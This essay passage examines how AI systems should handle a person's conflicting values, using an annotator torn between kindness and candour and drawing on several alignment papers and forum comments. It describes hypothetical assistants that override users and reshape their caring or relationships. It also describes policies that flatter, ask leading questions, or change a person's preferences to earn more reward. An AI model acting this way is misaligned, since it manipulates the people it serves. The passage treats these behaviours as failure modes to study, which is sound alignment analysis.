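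In the novel example, kindness and candour are the parts. The annotator's beliefs about her friend and the chapter make up the world model, and the process is whatever leads her to favour kindness in 60 per cent of her judgements. An AI system that is supposed to do "what she wants" could aim at the output of the process, the parts, or the whole system, and Kulveit and Hadshar see a failure in each.

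A system that aims at the output of a person's decision process goes by what she says or chooses. It will neglect any part of her that the process neglects, as voting can neglect some voters. A capable learner might also learn how the process works and win more approval by changing it. In their example, someone asks an AI assistant to make her more productive at work. She would work more if she stopped caring about friends, family, sports and art, so the assistant makes her stop caring. It may understand that she doesn't really want this, but it does what she asked.

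A system that tries to satisfy a person's conflicting parts learns what each part wants and replaces her way of resolving the conflict with a better one, such as a more efficient bargaining scheme. This can override the person. Suppose she asks for help choosing a holiday destination for herself and her partner. The assistant simulates years of her internal dialogue, concludes that she stays with him only because she fears living alone, and books a horrible destination to make them break up.

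A system that aims at the whole learns the parts, the process and the beliefs together. Kulveit and Hadshar find it unclear what should happen next, but assume that designers would usually give every component more computing power. Some values are harder to compute than others, so the components may not grow in proportion. For example, a model can judge a letter's kindness largely from its wording, but to judge the benefit of candour it has to predict whether the friend will revise her chapter. If it became better at judging the wording than at predicting the revision, it might lean towards kindness for that reason alone.

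The commenter avturchin proposed avoiding this problem by having AI systems do what people say and cause no damage. Kulveit replied that doing what someone says is roughly the same as following the output of that person's process. An instruction to cause no damage, if interpreted strictly, can also mean doing nothing, since almost any action carries some risk.

Kulveit and Hadshar don't compare kinds of reward model. The matches in this table extend their argument and are only approximate.

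| Target | Closest reward model | What settles the annotator's conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the process | One score per reply, fitted to her choices | How often each frame governed, and which other drafts she saw |
| The parts | Separate scores for kindness and candour | The weights or decision rule that a designer adds |
| The whole system | A weighted mixture of reward functions, or an AI judge trained to imitate her | Whatever developers do with the model afterwards |

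A distributional reward model, which records the variation in her verdicts but not its source, belongs somewhere between the first row and the last.

### Letting the designer settle it

The best reason for averaging is that people have to act while their values conflict, and so does a system that acts for them. This reason is stronger if the annotator's 60 per cent expresses a real but weak preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises most uses of a single reward but accepts one for narrow decisions such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how they would trade quality against cost or time against comfort. The paper makes this exception only where the decision involves no sharp practical or moral dilemma and the system is limited to the task.

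The letter about the novel doesn't fit that exception well, and the annotator's choices don't show that she has made the trade, because a recorded choice looks the same whatever led to it. Wang points out that someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by deliberating.

The case for letting the designer resolve the conflict is stronger than the case for averaging. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that annotators in RLHF usually judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than whether they personally like it, so an annotator's conflict may be about what a good assistant should do. They would align AI systems with standards suited to the systems' roles, and they think society should agree on these standards collectively. An employer can similarly tell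 staff how frank to be with customers, even if the staff are torn about it. A written rule that letters to friends must gently name one weakness would settle the annotator's case openly, and people could object to the rule.

Wang replies that criteria for a role can conflict too. A standard requiring assistants to be both kind and honest can contain the same conflict the annotator faced. Designers still have a fair claim to decide how their product behaves, but this doesn't entitle them to describe the result as what the annotator wanted.

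The argument for preserving the conflict starts from the fact that the annotator hasn't decided. If she favours praise 60 per cent of the time and the policy gives it 98 per cent of the time, the policy settles the matter without anyone being told. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that an AI system might reliably promote one outcome before people have formed a preference between the alternatives. They mention systems that steer people into particular careers because designers programmed the systems to treat those careers as best. A person could spend years in a career before learning that an assistant had chosen it for her.

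But a record of a conflict can go out of date. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a therapy chatbot trained on a reward model fitted to a user's current preferences. If the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may encourage them even if he would later have questioned them. An annotator who was torn in March and chose candour in June would have a milder version of this problem if the policy still treated her as torn.

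### Could a model resolve it?

Wang separates the problem of identifying a hard choice from what he calls the resolution problem. In his sense, a person resolves a hard choice by deliberating and forming a preference where they had none, without learning new facts. Tossing a coin selects an option but leaves the choice as hard as it was. Wang says that if Sartre's student deliberates and decides to join the Free French, the student has remade himself.

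Wang argues that AI agents can't do this, because no known technology lets them revise their objectives as autonomously as people do. Some systems modify their own reward models, but they follow learning rules that people designed for their own purposes. He takes this as a fact about current technology and doesn't claim to prove that it will last.

He also doubts that we should want such an agent. Its objectives might drift from ours, its decisions might become harder to explain, and some trade-offs between values may be for people to make even if a machine could make them. In favour of such an agent, he notes that it sometimes faces a serious choice when no person is available, and that picking at random then seems wrong. Wang gives no overall verdict.

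Even if the agent deliberated about the novel and came to prefer candour, the annotator would be as torn as before, because the preference would be the agent's. To settle the conflict on her behalf, the agent would have to predict what she would decide.

### What would a better-informed self decide?

Part of the annotator's conflict may come from missing information. If she learned that her friend was about to send the chapter to publishers, she might choose candour at once. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss AI systems that aim at a person's informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more or thought harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. Kulveit and Hadshar think it aims at the right problem, but they don't know how to express it as a training objective or code.

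Extrapolation is most convincing when a person's preferences would change because she learned something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences also change through drift or by choice, in which case the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. An annotator who knows every relevant fact about her friend could still resolve the conflict either way. The assistant in the holiday example also claimed to know what its user would conclude after years of reflection.

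Carroll and colleagues group coherent extrapolated volition with methods that pick one version of a person's preferences as correct and judge everything by it. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how this can go wrong. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to become one, but he then dislikes the life and no longer holds the preference that the assistant satisfied.

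Another remedy is to consult meta-preferences, a person's preferences about her own preferences. For example, the annotator might wish she preferred candour more often. Kulveit and Hadshar object that simple versions of this only move the conflict up to the meta-preferences, because a person can have several stable combinations of preferences and meta-preferences.

Suppose the annotator reflects on how much weight to give kindness relative to candour, on a scale from 0 to 1. If she starts above 0.5, each round of reflection makes her give kindness more weight, until she settles at 0.9. If she starts below 0.5, she settles at 0.1. She would endorse either result once she reached it. If instructions put her in a more candid mood, so that she started at 0.4 instead of 0.6, she would settle at 0.1 instead of 0.9. Reflection would then have magnified the effect of the instructions from 0.2 to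 0.8.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, accepts that there may be several stable results. He thinks many of them are good, and that any process with only one possible result must favour it somewhere. He is satisfied if we build a reasoning process we can trust by our own standards. Kulveit replied that he worries less about having several results than about setting up a process nobody understands. He would expect reasonable results from people who deliberated for thousands of years, but not from a series of language models that deliberated and decided how to train their successors.

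Steiner is right that more than one outcome can be acceptable. But in the annotator's case, this helps only if she does the reflecting herself or agrees to the process beforehand. If a developer's wording determines her starting point, the developer has influenced her conclusion. Kulveit has since said that repeated extrapolation from conflicting values could lead almost anywhere, including to very bad places, although he finds the extrapolations of existing AI systems surprisingly sane at times.

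A bargain between the parts has a different bias. Andrew Critch proved a theorem about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. If its policy is Pareto optimal, it must over time give priority to the party whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes. Kulveit and Hadshar call this a partial solution but find it somewhat cruel. Suppose that when the annotator judges by kindness, she expects criticism to make her friend give up, and when she judges by candour, she expects it to make her friend revise. If the friend revises, candour gains influence over later decisions, even though a wrong forecast doesn't make kindness less important.

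### Asking the person

The annotator can form a preference by deliberating, which Wang thinks a model can't do. In a comment on the post, baturinsky argues that thinking and arguing about values is itself part of human values. On this view, an AI system should leave such decisions to people where possible as an end in itself, not merely to get better answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly hold that in a hard choice, a good assistant helps the person make an informed decision and remains agnostic about which option is better.

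Who should be asked depends on whose conflict matters. The annotator judged drafts for training, but the user requesting the letter knows the friend who will receive it. If the user knows that her friend wants frankness, a developer has no reason to prefer the annotator's unresolved conflict to the user's answer. The annotator's conflict is still useful because it shows that the question is worth asking. If developers ask the annotator instead, her answer may affect letters for many users she never meets. The case for asking the annotator is strongest when she is also the user, as when someone trains a reward model for her own assistant.

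Asking the person to resolve every conflict takes up her time. If an assistant handles 200 requests a day for her and her frames disagree about a tenth of them, she would spend ten minutes a day answering questions, at half a minute each. She might also start answering without deliberating, and the developer would again be recording her moods. The assistant could ask only about important choices and reuse her answers in similar cases, but someone would have to define "important" and "similar".

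People partly construct a preference when someone asks for it, so the wording of a question can also change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a well-known experiment in which people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when researchers described its survival rate instead of its mortality rate, although the probabilities were identical. A user who is torn may likewise give different answers to "Do you want to spare her feelings?" and "Do you want to be honest with her?"

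A policy could learn to exploit this. In the earlier example, asking the user which frame to apply was worth 6.4 on average, without subtracting anything for her time, because she chose kindness 60 per cent of the time. A leading question that raised this to 90 per cent would be worth 9.1. More generally, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how a system that adds up rewards across contexts can gain by persuading users to give it instructions that are easier to satisfy. A developer could remove the incentive here by rescaling the values so that the best letter earned 1 under either frame. The developer could also set the wording of the question before training.

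### Changing the person instead of serving her

A policy that receives less reward when its user is conflicted has an incentive to make her less conflicted. Carroll and colleagues study this kind of incentive by modeling a person whose reward function changes over time, partly in response to the AI system's actions. The same action can then be good by her earlier preferences but bad by her later ones. Their examples involve preferences that a person holds at different times, so applying them to frames she holds at the same time is an inference.

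In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up content and no longer conflicted, but her earlier self might have been horrified.

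Carroll and colleagues consider a simplified setting in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after the AI system has moved her to the second. Suppose the system evaluates each reward by her preferences at that moment. They prove that if the second function allows a higher long-run average reward than the system could earn without influencing her, every optimal policy influences her over a long enough period.

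If we treat the torn annotator as valuing each letter at its average across her frames, the policy can earn at most 6 per letter, by sending praise. If it turned her wholly to kindness, the same letters would earn 10. Even if changing her lost the policy 40 units of reward, it would recover them after ten letters. If the candour values were multiplied by twenty, leaving her torn would earn 8.6 per letter, turning her to kindness 10 and turning her to candour 20, so the policy would push her towards candour instead. The arbitrary exchange rate that determines the average can therefore also determine which of her values the policy is rewarded for removing.

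Training on one reply at a time makes long-term persuasion less likely, but it doesn't remove every incentive to persuade. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to judging events by the person's final preferences, because annotators choose after reading the answers. A reply can therefore win by flattering or persuading them. For example, a draft that opens by saying real friends tell the truth might make the annotator favor candor when comparing that draft with another.

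Kanwal and Tran would restrict what an AI system may do to a person's preferences. They describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and propose a cap on the conflict between layers:

Σ γᵗ · D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over time steps t. θₜ is the state of the person's preferences, sₜ is her situation and her beliefs about it, and D measures how far the layers disagree. The factor γ can discount later conflict, and ε is the amount of conflict that the designers tolerate. Kindness and candour may both belong to the layer of values, so applying the cap to them extends the proposal. A policy could satisfy it by helping the annotator think, but also by wearing down one of her values.

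A separate limit on influence is meant to prevent the second method. It compares the person's expected preferences under the policy with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor, and limits the difference both at each step and in total. As written, the limit misses changes that leave the expected preferences the same. Suppose the annotator gives kindness a weight of 0.6 and would keep it under the baseline. A policy makes her value only kindness with probability 0.6 and only candour with probability 0.4. Her expected weight on kindness is still 0.6, so the measured influence is zero, yet her conflict disappears either way. Kanwal and Tran also require that the person endorse the outcome at the end, but by then she would have no opposing value on which to base an objection.

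Comparing the full range of possible outcomes instead of the averages would expose this policy. But the total limit would still count any lasting change again at every later step, so a helpful question that led her to settle the matter for good could use up the limit just as manipulation would. Kanwal and Tran present their mathematics as a sketch and leave the choice of measures open. They also propose, without a formula, that a system should keep a person's options open when her preferences conflict, which is a reason not to remove either value.

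Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for people whose preferences change, and conclude that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their most cautious proposal allows a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. It then rules out any of these policies that another one dominates.

Applying this test to the novel requires only the annotator's judgement, within each frame, of whether each letter is better than no letter. Suppose she considers false praise worse than silence when she judges by candour, and finds the other two drafts at least as good as silence under both frames. If the policy must commit to one letter, it rules out praise and sends the gentle criticism, which dominates the blunt verdict. But if she also considers any criticism worse than silence when she judges by kindness, no letter passes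 and the policy sends nothing. Carroll and colleagues say that when a system has no unambiguously good actions available, its developers may need to reconsider whether to build it at all.
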